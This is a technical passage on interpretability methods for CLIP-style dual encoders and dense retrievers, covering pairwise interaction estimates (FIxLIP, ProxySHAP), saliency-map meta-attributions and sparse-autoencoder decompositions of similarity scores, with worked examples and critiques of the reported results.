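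To reduce the pairs to one value per feature, Baniecki and colleagues prove that the right formula is

eᵢ + p Σⱼ eᵢⱼ.

Each pair term is multiplied by p because it counts only if the partner is visible, which happens with probability p. With p = 0.5, "not" gets −0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, which is its Banzhaf value. The row sums in the linear example had no such factor because all the features were present.

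In one explanation by Baniecki and colleagues, for a caption that mentions a doll and two parking meters, the strongest interaction was between "doll" and an image patch with the word "dollar" on it. They suggest that the model may be right for the wrong reasons. This is plausible, since relevance propagation led to a similar finding about text logos. But a single picture is weak evidence, and covering the word "dollar" with ordinary background would be a more direct test.

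### Two million scores from 3,072 encodings

Most models would need a separate run for every masked pair. With a dual encoder, FIxLIP can mask and encode the two inputs separately:

1. Draw 2,048 masks for the photograph and run each masked photograph through the image tower.
2. Draw 1,024 masks for the caption and run each masked caption through the text tower.
3. Compute the cosine of every image embedding with every caption embedding.
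4. Fit the formula to all the resulting scores.

The 3,072 encodings give 2,048 × 1,024 = 2,097,152 scores. Scoring that many pairs separately would take over four million encodings.

This works because FIxLIP masks each feature independently, so the photograph's masks don't depend on the caption's. It isn't known whether the Shapley weights can be split between the two inputs in the same way. In the experiments, Baniecki and colleagues had to sample masked pairs one at a time for Shapley interactions, and got 131,072 scores in about the time the combined method took to produce 2,097,152.

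They report a speedup of more than 20 times for running the model and about 5 times for the whole procedure. The model speedup is far smaller than the reduction in the number of encodings, and they note that it can depend on batch size and therefore on GPU memory. The overall speedup is lower because sampling the masks and solving the least-squares problem also take time, and their Python code for these steps is not fully optimised.

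The two million scores are not independent, since each masked photograph appears in 1,024 of them. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error is still unbiased. They also prove that, with m₁ masked photographs and m₂ masked captions, its variance is at most (m₁ + m₂)/(m₁m₂) times the variance from a single random pair. In this example, the factor is about 1/683, so the scores are equivalent to between 683 and 2,097,152 independent ones for this estimate. The result applies to the error of a given formula. It doesn't cover the coefficients that minimise that error, so it doesn't show how much a particular cell would change if someone ran the method again with new masks.

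### Too many pairs to fit

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. The CLIP example, with 196 patches and 30 tokens, has 25,425 pairs. Two million scores may not be enough to estimate them all, because the scores come from a limited number of distinct photographs and captions.

By default, Baniecki and colleagues divide the masks according to the number of features in each input. For 196 patches and 30 tokens, this rule gives 9,462 masked photographs and 222 masked captions. Besides the constant, the part of the formula that depends on the caption alone has 30 coefficients for single tokens and 435 for pairs, which are too many to determine from 222 captions. The 19,110 coefficients for pairs of patches are also too many to determine from 9,462 photographs.

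FIxLIP therefore reduces the number of pairs in one of two ways. By default, it calculates first-order values, which takes little compute, then keeps the 72 features with the largest absolute values and fits only the 2,556 pairs among them. Here, the rule for dividing the 72 places would keep 62 patches and 10 tokens.

This filter can discard the features that interact most. In the toy model with p = 0.5, "good" and "bad" both have a first-order value of 0, because their positive and negative effects cancel. A filter that kept one word would keep "not" and drop the two words it interacts with, although the score depends on all three. Baniecki and colleagues mention Archipelago, a method that searches for interactions directly, as a possible replacement.

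The other option is to keep all the features but fit only the cross-input pairs, along with the constant and main effects. This seems the better choice for someone who wants an attribution matrix. Because the masks are independent, leaving out the within-input pairs does not change the cross-input coefficients, apart from sampling noise, though it makes the formula worse at predicting scores.

With a full grid of masked photographs and captions, this smaller fit also splits into two easy ones. We can fit each image embedding as a constant vector plus one vector for every visible patch, and do the same for the caption embeddings and their tokens. The cell for a patch and a token is then the dot product of their vectors. Integrated Jacobians have the same structure, but they compute a patch's vector from gradients along a path, while here it is the average change in the embedding when the patch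 appears. We now have to estimate only 31 vectors from the 222 captions, which is feasible.

The two methods also divide larger joint effects differently. If three caption words act jointly with one patch, integrated Jacobians along a straight line assign each word a third of the effect, while FIxLIP with p = 0.5 assigns each a quarter and puts the rest in other coefficients.

### Fitting decision trees first

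When the model can score only a few thousand masked pairs, even the filtered formula has too many unknowns. With 72 features, it has 2,629 coefficients, including the constant and main effects. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this with ProxySHAP, introduced in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySHAP trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the score from the list of visible features, then computes the interactions of the trees exactly.

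The interactions can be computed exactly because each leaf of a tree adds a fixed amount to the score when certain features are visible and others are masked. Suppose a leaf adds 0.08 whenever the word "dog" and a certain patch are visible and the word "cat" is masked. With p = 0.5, "cat" is masked half the time, so this leaf adds 0.04 to the interaction between "dog" and the patch. It adds −0.04 to the interaction between "dog" and "cat", because revealing "cat" removes the effect. Each pair's interaction is the sum of these contributions over all leaves, and the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the trees. An earlier method, ProxySPEX, also used trees, but its worst-case time grew exponentially with their depth.

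If two features never occur on the same path through a tree, their estimated interaction is exactly zero. This helps when most pairs don't interact, because it leaves fewer values to estimate from the same scores. It also introduces bias, because trees trained on few masks can miss weak interactions.

ProxySHAP can correct this bias by estimating the interactions in the trees' prediction errors and adding them to the result. With the correction, the values become exact once the method has scored every possible mask. With fewer masks, the correction adds noise, which grows with the number of features and the size of the groups. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features or for very large numbers of masks.

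ProxySHAP was tested on two versions of CLIP with 200 image–caption pairs from COCO, each with about 60 to 72 features after filtering, and with budgets of 1,000 to 100,000 model calls. Each explanation was judged by how well it identified sets of features that keep the similarity score high or make it low. For both models, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better results than the original regression and ProxySPEX. Adding the correction made the computation take about ten times as long and did not improve the estimates.

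Better results at the low end are expected, since 1,000 scores cannot determine a regression with about 2,000 coefficients. The comparison at the high end is less relevant to dual encoders. Thies and colleagues count one call as one photograph and one caption going through the two towers, so 100,000 calls correspond to 200,000 encodings. FIxLIP gets two million scores from 3,072 encodings by combining embeddings. A more useful comparison for dual encoders would give both methods the same number of encodings and let both combine the resulting embeddings.

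Like InteractionLIME, ProxySHAP depends on its settings. On other datasets, tuning the tree ensemble substantially improved its accuracy. Tuning takes a lot of computation, but at small and medium budgets, a fixed set of values that had often done well performed about as well as full tuning.

### Phrases instead of tokens in medical captions

Rymarski and colleagues' extension of FIxLIP masks whole phrases such as "saddle embolus", which also reduces the number of unknowns. Thirty tokens form 435 pairs within the caption, whereas six phrases form only 15, so the same number of masks provides much more data for each coefficient.

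Rymarski and colleagues used 50,000 masks per example on captions from ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images. On short captions, the formulas based on noun phrases or parsed phrases ranked the scores of masked inputs almost correctly, with a median rank correlation close to 0.9. Their median adjusted R², the share of variation that a formula accounts for after a penalty for its number of terms, was above 0.7. On long captions, the adjusted R² for raw tokens fell below zero in two cases, and they suggest that 50,000 masks may be too few for so many tokens. These results support grouping tokens into phrases when masks are scarce, but they don't show that the model itself processes the phrases as units.

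They also looked at what the explanations revealed about BiomedCLIP on individual images:

- Turning a liver scan upside down lowered the score from 0.459 to 0.306, and the strongest interactions moved from the anatomy to the numbers printed on the image.
- In a breast scan with an arrow pointing to a nodule, the arrow contributed more than the nodule did.
- The model appeared to tell the left breast from the right by its position in the image, and it failed to do so when the image was transformed.

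Rymarski and colleagues conclude that the model often relies on marks people have added to the images. That would be a serious fault in a medical system. The examples make this reasonable to suspect, but testing it would require erasing the arrows from many images and scoring them again.

The parser can also make mistakes that affect the explanation. In the breast example, it put "breast" and "nodule" in separate phrases, so the explanation could not show their effect as one unit.

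### Unnatural inputs and unstable cells

CLIP was trained on complete photographs and captions, but most of the inputs it receives from masking methods are photographs with areas greyed out and captions with words missing. Its scores for these inputs may have little to do with how it scores the original. A caption reduced to "a the on" no longer describes anything, and a photograph with most of its patches missing may be unrecognisable. Baniecki and colleagues introduced p partly to address this problem, because a higher p keeps more of the input visible.

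But a higher p makes the estimates noisier, because measuring an interaction requires examples with both features, with only one of them and with neither. At p = 0.9, both are missing in only 1% of the masks. If the formula's errors stay the same size, the variance of a pair coefficient is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p))². Reaching the same precision then takes about 1.4 times as many independent masks at p = 0.7 as at p = 0.5, and nearly 8 times as many at p = 0.9.

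How the program draws the masks also matters. Baniecki and colleagues keep each feature visible with probability p, while the formula in the BiomedCLIP study uses masks that are all equally likely and then weights them. The two methods are the same at p = 0.5. At p = 0.7 with 70 features, however, a few masks with many visible features get nearly all the weight, so 50,000 equally likely masks are only about as informative as one or two drawn with p = 0.7.

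Running the method twice with different random masks is a simple check for noise. Cells that change sign between the runs are not worth interpreting. Another check is to compare the formula's predictions with the model's actual scores on new masks. If the predictions are poor even with many masks, the model probably depends on effects of three or more features, and collecting more masks won't help. Baniecki and colleagues found that their formulas fitted less well as the number of tokens grew.

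For a dual encoder, there is also a cheap way to find out what happens close to the original input. We remove one patch at a time from the photograph and one word at a time from the caption, with everything else visible. The interaction between patch i and word j is then

(g(a) − g(a without i)) · (h(b) − h(b without j)),

where g and h are the towers, with the division by length included if the score is a cosine. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, this takes 228 encodings and gives all 5,880 cells without any fitting or random sampling. In the toy model, the cell for "good" and "bad" is 1 and the cell for "not" and "bad" is 2, which are the values FIxLIP approaches as p approaches 1.

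These cells don't add up to the score, and they can miss important objects. If a dog covers twenty patches, masking one of them may hardly change the embedding, so every cell for the dog can be close to zero. Masking the whole dog at once avoids this, and the result can be compared with FIxLIP's. If masking the whole dog and the word "dog" gives a clearly positive interaction but the FIxLIP cells for the same region sum to a negative number, the FIxLIP matrix is a poor guide to how the model scored the original pair.

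## Turning a one-sided saliency map into pair interactions

Many people who work with CLIP already use saliency maps, which are heatmaps with one value per image patch for a given caption. These maps take a fraction of a second to compute, but they don't show which word of the caption made a patch important. Meta-attribution, a method from 2026, identifies the word by recomputing the map for captions with words missing.

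### Three kinds of map

The common saliency maps for CLIP use different parts of the same calculation. In the last attention layer of the image tower, each patch i has a value vector vᵢ, and the class token receives the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ. The weights aᵢ are a softmax over the similarities between the class token's query and the patches' keys.

A raw attention map shows only the weights aᵢ, so it is the same for every caption. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the map depend on the output being explained. In each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over the attention heads. This gives a matrix Ā for the layer. They then start with R equal to the identity matrix, apply

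R ← R + ĀR

layer by layer, and read off the class token's row. The product ĀR captures indirect routes. If patch 2 takes 0.3 from patch 1 in one layer and the class token takes 0.5 from patch 2 in the next, patch 1 gets 0.15. The resulting generic attention map shows which patches could have reached the class token through links that raise the score. It can't show that a patch lowered the score.

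MaskCLIP, by contrast, discards the attention weights. Zhou, Loy and Dai built it in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) to label pixels, not to explain scores. It sends each patch's value vector through the final linear layers into the shared embedding space and takes the cosine with the caption's embedding. The map therefore shows which patches resemble the caption, whether or not the model used them, so a patch with almost no attention can be the brightest. *TraceCLIP* (2026) keeps the attention weight in the product, so a patch that contributes little to the class token gets a short vector.

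Grad-ECLIP, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, combines values, attention and gradients. Its value for patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c),

where c runs over the coordinates of the value vector, w_c is the gradient of the score with respect to coordinate c of the attention output at the class token, and λᵢ is a modified attention weight. The map shows which patches push the score up through this layer.

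The derivation takes several shortcuts. It treats the image embedding as a sum of contributions from the layers and the score as a linear function of each contribution, then keeps only the last layer for images. It also replaces that layer's several attention heads with one. Zhao and colleagues found the softmax weights too sparse to be useful for λᵢ, so they rescale the similarities to run from 0 to 1. For example, three patches with similarities of 10, 8 and 2 have softmax weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003 but rescaled weights of 1, 0.75 and 0, which makes the second patch look far more important than it was in the model's own attention.

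Zhao and colleagues tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked pixels from ImageNet photographs, up to half of each picture, and measuring how often CLIP still chose the right class. They also ran the test in reverse, inserting the highest-ranked pixels first. The table gives the average accuracy over the steps, with the true class name as the caption:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
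|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.383 | 0.249 | 0.012 |
| Generic attention | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.023 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.012 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.017 |

Grad-ECLIP was the best of these four on both tests. With λᵢ set to 1 everywhere, it still scored 0.254 and 0.372, so the questionable weights account for little of its advantage.

Heatmaps also seemed to help people predict the model's output. In a study with 34 participants, the share who correctly guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher rose from 67.6% to 80.0% when they saw Grad-ECLIP maps. But participants always did the set with maps second, so some of the gain may come from practice.

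### Why not run the map once per word?

One way to get a matrix is to use each word as its own caption and put the resulting maps side by side. Zhao and colleagues provide some support for this. On 60 COCO images, they compared the map for a phrase such as "young horse" with the sum of the maps for "young" and "horse". The average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjective-noun phrases and 0.981 for verb-noun phrases. They infer that CLIP splits a phrase into words and matches each one separately.

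Those figures don't establish that CLIP adds, because taking the larger of the two word maps at each patch, instead of adding them, gave nearly the same results (0.962 and 0.974). Also, the user wants to know what "horse" contributed to the score of the full caption, but a map for the caption "horse" explains only the score of that one-word caption. Zhao and colleagues leave linking each word of a sentence to image regions for future work.

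### The map's value as a game

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) addresses that problem for first-order maps in general. It treats the map's value for one feature as the payoff of a game whose players are the other features. It then divides the payoff among them using Shapley values, which average each player's effect over all the orders in which the players could join the game.

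Write φᵢ(S) for the value the map gives feature i when only the features in S are visible. The game for target i is

νᵢ(S) = φᵢ(S ∪ {i}),

so the target itself always stays visible. With d features in all, the meta-attribution of feature j on feature i is the Shapley value of j in this game:

φ(j→i) = Σ_S [νᵢ(S ∪ {j}) − νᵢ(S)] / [(d−1) · C(d−2, |S|)],

where S runs over all sets that contain neither i nor j, and C(d−2, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. The individual effect φ(i→i) is νᵢ(∅), the value of feature i when everything else is masked.

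The pieces add up to the original value:

φᵢ = φ(i→i) + Σ φ(j→i), summed over all j other than i.

This follows from the completeness of Shapley values.

For a photograph and a caption, the target is a patch of the photograph and the players are the caption's words. The whole photograph stays visible. A patch's value under the full caption equals its value under an empty caption plus one contribution from each word. Repeating this for every patch fills a patch-by-word attribution matrix.

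### How interaction leaks into single features

The function f = x₁ + x₁x₂², which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli work out in symbols, shows why it matters that the target stays visible. With x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and a reference of zero, f is 2 + 18 = 20. The 2 is the main effect of x₁, and x₂ has none. The 18 is pure interaction because it disappears if either feature is zero.

The ordinary Shapley value of x₁ is 11, its own 2 plus half of the 18. Masking x₂ lowers this value to 2, and masking x₁ lowers it to 0. The serial Shapley value applies the Shapley formula again to these numbers, counting x₁ as a player. Revealing x₁ before x₂ adds 2 and revealing it after x₂ adds 11, so x₁ gets an average of 6.5 as its individual effect, 4.5 more than the correct 2. Meta-attribution keeps x₁ visible and reveals only x₂, which raises the value from 2 to 11. This gives x₁ an individual effect of 2 and x₂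 a contribution of 9.

Integrated Hessians, which apply integrated gradients twice, leak for the same reason. The first application gives x₁ the value x₁ + x₁x₂²/3, which is 2 + 6 = 8. The second moves both features up from zero together and splits the 6 again, a third to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. The individual effect of x₁ becomes 2 + 2 = 4. The first application gives x₂ the value 12, and the same split leaves 8 of that as an individual effect, although x₂ has no effect on its own.

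| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂ on x₁ | x₁ on x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial Shapley value | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of Shapley values | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Meta-attribution of gradient × input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |

Integrated Hessians put 10 of the 18 units of interaction into single-feature terms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, had already described this effect and derived its size. For a term x₁ᵐx₂ⁿ, integrated Hessians assign the fractions m²/(m+n)² to x₁ alone and n²/(m+n)² to x₂ alone, which are 1/9 and 4/9 here. Their proposed fix computes the pure single and pair effects directly from the function's values and uses integrated Hessians only for the rest.

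For Shapley values and integrated gradients, meta-attribution adds little except direction. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli prove that summing its two directions gives existing interaction measures, one of them from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn. The advance is that it also works for saliency maps such as Grad-ECLIP, which had no pair version.

### Why the two directions differ

With integrated gradients, x₂ contributes 6 to the value of x₁, while x₁ contributes 12 to the value of x₂. Because x₂ is squared, integrated gradients give it twice as much of the interaction, so its value falls more when x₁ is masked than the value of x₁ does when x₂ is masked.

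The function and its interaction of 18 are the same in every row of the table, but the two directions are equal for Shapley values and unequal for integrated gradients. The direction therefore depends on how the map divides an interaction, and doesn't show that x₁ influences x₂ inside the model. This suggests a more modest reading of Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli's claim that their framework exposes "the inherent directionality of feature interactions".

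In a dual encoder, the effect of the word "dog" on an image patch is a change in the image map, and the effect of the patch on "dog" is a change in the text map. Grad-ECLIP computes the image map from the last layer of the image tower and the text map from the last eight layers of the text tower, so the two effects need not match. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli compute only the effects of words on patches.

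### Running it on a photograph and a short caption

1. Run the photograph through the image tower once. Hiding words doesn't change this step.
2. Make every masked version of the caption. Eight words give 2⁸ = 256 versions, including the full and the empty caption.
3. Encode each version and recompute the map for it.
4. For every patch and word, compute the Shapley value from the 256 maps.

Suppose the map gives a patch showing a black dog's head 0.1 for the empty caption, 0.2 for "black", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.9 for "black dog". "Dog" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its cell is the average, 0.55. "Black" adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its cell is 0.25. The two cells and the 0.1 for the empty caption add up to 0.9, the value for the full caption.

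The same four values also give a joint effect of the two words on the patch, 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This effect involves three features, so it has no cell in an ordinary attribution matrix, which covers only pairs. In one photograph of two dogs, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli found that the token "york" pointed to both dogs, while "york" and "shire" together pointed only to the Yorkshire terrier.

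They recommend exact calculation for fewer than 20 players. Twenty words would need about a million maps. For longer captions, they suggest sampling masks at random, which suits this task because all the patches can share the same masked captions.

MaskCLIP takes even less work. Its value for a patch is the dot product of a fixed patch vector and the caption's embedding, both scaled to length one. Since Shapley values are linear, we can compute each word's average effect on the embedding once, then take its dot product with every patch vector. The resulting cells have the same form as those from integrated Jacobians.

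SigLIP-2 has no class token, so the maps need adapting first. For the generic attention map, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli replace the class token's attention with that of the model's pooling layer.

### What the matrix inherits from the map

Meta-attribution divides whatever value the map produces, so the map's errors carry over. With MaskCLIP, the matrix shows how each word changes a patch's resemblance to the caption, even for patches the model did not use. On a two-billion-parameter version of MetaCLIP-2, MaskCLIP's maps were uninterpretable, and Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli left that combination out of their results. They suspect that after 32 layers each patch's value vector contains information from the whole image.

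Grad-ECLIP loses mismatches because it sets negative values to zero. If adding "ball" to the caption lowers a patch's value from −0.1 to −0.4, both values become 0, and so does the matrix cell for that patch and "ball". Postponing this step until after the Shapley calculation would keep the mismatch in the matrix. Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum should also wait, because the Shapley calculation subtracts one map from another and the maps need to be on the same scale.

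The pieces also need not add up to the function's value. In the last row of the table, they add up to 56 for a function whose value is 20, because gradient × input already gives x₁ and x₂ a total of 56. Grad-ECLIP's values have no fixed relation to the cosine either, so a cell of 0.55 does not mean that "dog" and the patch account for 0.55 of the score.

Like other masking methods, this one also needs maps for unnatural captions with missing words, such as "a on the". Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli remove the words by default. Switching to attention masking or filler tokens changed their scores for matching words to the right image by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reassuring for short captions of object names, but they did not test longer sentences this way.

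Checking the map takes little extra computation. The masked captions already have embeddings, so their cosines with the photograph's embedding give each word's exact Shapley value for the score itself. If "dog" contributes most to the score but its cells have a small total, the map is missing much of that word's effect.

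## Decomposing a text-retrieval score with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the finished embeddings, whereas gradients, relevance propagation and masking divide a score among words or image patches. The SAE rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a language model then names the directions, for example "kidney stones". This explains the score as a match between named concepts, which helps when a query contains "womb" and the passage contains "uterus". An SAE doesn't show which words produced a concept, so finding those words still requires a token-pair method. The usual explanation lists only the concepts that both embeddings share, which can leave out much of the score.

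### How an SAE works

For an embedding x, an SAE computes

z = TopK(W(x − b) + c) and x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ.

The first formula, the encoder, computes one number for each direction in the dictionary, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second formula rebuilds the embedding from those k numbers. The wᵢ are the dictionary's directions, each of length one, and b is a bias vector, the same for every input, that typically starts near the middle of the training embeddings. An SAE feature is one direction together with its activation zᵢ on a given input. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the reconstruction error, x − x̂, as small as possible over many embeddings.

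Because the SAE is limited to k = 32 features, it reconstructs embeddings well only if its directions match patterns that recur across texts. Without this limit, any complete set of axes, including the model's own arbitrary coordinates, would reconstruct the embedding perfectly.

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained SAEs for SimLM, a dense retriever with 768-number embeddings. Each SAE's dictionary has 24,576 directions, 32 times the length of an embedding. They used 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, as training data. Queries and passages go through the same SAE, so a feature has the same direction in both.

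GPT-4.1 mini named each feature with a description of one to eight words, based on the 30 passages that activate it most. A separate test checked whether the features have a recognisable meaning. A language model received nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one that doesn't, and had to pick out the intruder. It succeeded 86% of the time for SAE features with k = 32, 76% with k = 128, and 46% for SimLM's own 768 coordinates. Guessing would give 10%. So SAE features are much easier to interpret than raw coordinates, but they get harder as k rises and the reconstruction improves.

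The names given to features can still be poor. In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) used a tool to find the tokens responsible for each activation and GPT-4o mini to turn those tokens into a description. One of the top features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees was named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", which apparently mixes tennis courts and courts of law. One of the top features for a query about American football was named "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", which seems to describe the labelling procedure rather than the text.

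### What the dot product expands into

Let z be the query's activations, y the document's, and e the two reconstruction errors:

q = b + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ + e_q and d = b + Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ + e_d.

Multiplying these out gives four groups of terms:

- shared features: Σᵢ zᵢyᵢ
- different features whose directions overlap: Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢyⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)
- bias: b·b + b·Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ + b·Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ
- error: e_q·d̂ + q̂·e_d + e_q·e_d

Together they equal the score exactly. If the score is a cosine, we divide every term by the lengths of q and d.

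Take a dictionary with three directions. The first two overlap, with w₁·w₂ = 0.3, and w₃ is at right angles to both. The query's activations are (0.8, 0, 0.4), the document's are (0, 0.7, 0.5), and the bias and errors are zero. The first two groups then form an attribution matrix whose rows and columns are features instead of words:

| | Document feature 1 (0) | Document feature 2 (0.7) | Document feature 3 (0.5) |
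|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature 1 (0.8) | 0 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Query feature 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query feature 3 (0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

The score is 0.368. Only feature 3 is active in both texts, so a list of shared features would cover 54% of the score. The other 46% comes from query feature 1 matching document feature 2.

Some feature directions must overlap, because the dictionary has 24,576 of them and at most 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can all be at right angles to each other. Even tiny overlaps can together contribute more to the score than the shared features do. Suppose each text has 32 active features, all with an activation of 0.18, and the texts share eight of them. The shared features contribute 8 × 0.18², or 0.26. The 1,016 pairs of different features contribute 0.33 if their directions overlap by only 0.01 on average.

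Some of these terms reflect real matches. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats a high cosine between two dictionary directions as a sign that the features are redundant. If the query activates one of two near-duplicates and the document activates the other, the texts match on that concept, but the match doesn't appear in the list of shared features.

In *No More K-means*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a search engine that gives every token its own embedding and compares two tokens using only the features they share. They show that the resulting score stays close to the original token similarity if the reconstruction error is small and the active directions are nearly at right angles. Both conditions can be checked on any pair of embeddings.

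The bias terms resemble the reference terms of the four-term difference. For a given query, the first two are the same for every document, so they don't affect the ranking. The third, b·Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ, is a main effect of the document, so it can rank one document above another whatever the query is.

### How much retrieval quality the shared features keep

Nobody seems to have published the four groups for a real retriever, but Kang and colleagues give results from which we can infer their importance. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, BGE and MiniCPM, and ran searches in three ways: with the original embeddings, with the reconstructed ones, and with the dot product of the activations alone, which is the shared-feature term. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the position of the first relevant passage. On MS MARCO it was:

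| | BGE, k = 32 | BGE, k = 128 | MiniCPM, k = 32 | MiniCPM, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.3605 | 0.3605 | 0.3770 | 0.3770 |
| Reconstructed embeddings | 0.2984 | 0.3455 | 0.3128 | 0.3535 |
| Shared features only | 0.2721 | 0.3306 | 0.1908 | 0.2953 |

The second row removes the error terms, and the third also removes the bias terms and the terms between different features. For BGE with k = 32, removing the error terms causes most of the loss in retrieval quality. For MiniCPM, removing the other terms causes about twice as much loss as removing the error terms. Kang and colleagues suggest that MiniCPM's embeddings, which are three times as long as BGE's, need more active features. That can't be the whole reason, because the same 32 features give far better results when the search uses the full reconstruction. The loss in retrieval quality doesn't measure how much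 the removed terms contribute to any one score, but these results make it risky to explain a MiniCPM score by its shared features alone.

SAEs are ordinarily trained to reconstruct each embedding separately, and small reconstruction errors can change the order of documents. Kang and colleagues therefore trained these SAEs with an added penalty for changes in how a query's scores are distributed over its relevant documents. With k = 128, the penalty raised the MRR of the shared features from 0.2760 to 0.3306.

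Park and colleagues used the ordinary objective on SimLM and found a similar trade-off. With k = 32, the squared reconstruction error was 19% of the error from always predicting the average embedding, and the MRR over the top ten results fell from 0.411 to 0.328. With k = 128, the error was 11% and the MRR was 0.371. The dictionary also worked on texts it had not been trained on. With k = 128, the reconstructed embeddings kept 89% of the MRR on a collection about COVID-19 and 94% on one about nutrition, compared with 90% on MS MARCO itself.

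SAEs can also decompose a retriever's inner layers. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains an SAE for each layer and compares a query's features with and without extra text appended. Retrieval with the SAEs' reconstructions also largely matched the original retrieval.

### Concept lists for SimLM

Park and colleagues asked six graduate students to use the named features. In one task, the students saw the features of a passage and had to pick out that passage from a set of ten. They were right 94% of the time. In another, they saw a query, two passages and the features of all three, and had to say which passage SimLM ranked higher. Their accuracy was between 90% and 94% in three settings.

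The reported results include no group that saw the passages without the features, so some of that accuracy may come from reading the texts. The most informative setting paired an irrelevant passage that SimLM ranked in its top 1,000 with a relevant passage that it ranked outside the top 1,000. Someone going by the text alone would tend to choose the relevant passage and be wrong. The students were right 92% of the time, so the features probably helped.

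However, they saw weighted activations, not the ones in the dot product. Park and colleagues multiply each activation by a weight that is high for rare features and close to zero for common ones. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the weighting reduces the activation of "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0 and raises that of "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" from 0.90 to 5.80. The weighted list describes the passage better. But a feature with a raw activation of 4.94 can contribute a great deal to SimLM's score, so hiding it is reasonable only when the goal is to explain why one passage scored higher than another and both activate the feature about equally.

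One failed retrieval shows how easy it is to read too much into such lists. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the top 1,000. Park and colleagues point out that the query shares an immune-system feature with the wrong passage but does not activate the correct passage's feature for viruses that need host cells. They conclude that SimLM scores the correct passage too low because the relevant features don't match.

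The published activations don't settle this. If we multiply them, the features for "pathogens" and "living" that the query shares with the correct passage total 34.5, while the three listed features it shares with the wrong passage total 29.4. These products favour the passage that SimLM missed, but they aren't parts of its score, because the activations are weighted and come from lists of the strongest features. The table also gives the same name, "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions", to feature 4166 in the query and feature 8306 in the wrong passage. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the two features have the same meaning, and a list of shared features leaves out the term for their match. Adding that term at full overlap would put the wrong passage ahead, at 37.2.

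### Searching with the features themselves

One way to make the shared-feature list complete is to rank documents by it. Park and colleagues do this with an index that works like a keyword index but stores features instead of words. The score adds up the features that a query and a passage share, with BM25's adjustments for rare terms and long documents. On MS MARCO:

| | MRR, top ten | Index size |
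|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.67 GB |
| Feature index, k = 32 | 0.343 | 0.57 GB |
| Feature index, k = 128 | 0.368 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM | 0.411 | 26 GB |

The index is especially useful when keyword search fails. For 988 of the 6,980 test queries, BM25 did not find the correct passage in its top 1,000. On these queries, the larger feature index had an MRR of 0.143, compared with 0.185 for SimLM. Without the adjustments, the plain dot product of the activations had an MRR of only 0.316 on the full set with k = 128.

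Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, apply the idea to medical search. They train the SAE both to reconstruct embeddings and to give a query and its relevant passages similar activations, and they rank by the cosine of the activations. They explain a ranking by the features that most separate two passages. For the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", a highly relevant passage came first and an irrelevant one sixth:

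| Feature | Query | First passage | Sixth passage | Query × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 | 0.114 |
| Kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| Kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 | −0.049 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0 | 0.031 |

The last column gives the product of the activations, before the length scaling used in cosine similarity. These products explain the gap between the two passages. The last row shows why feature names need checking, since the query is about an impact but not a pandemic.

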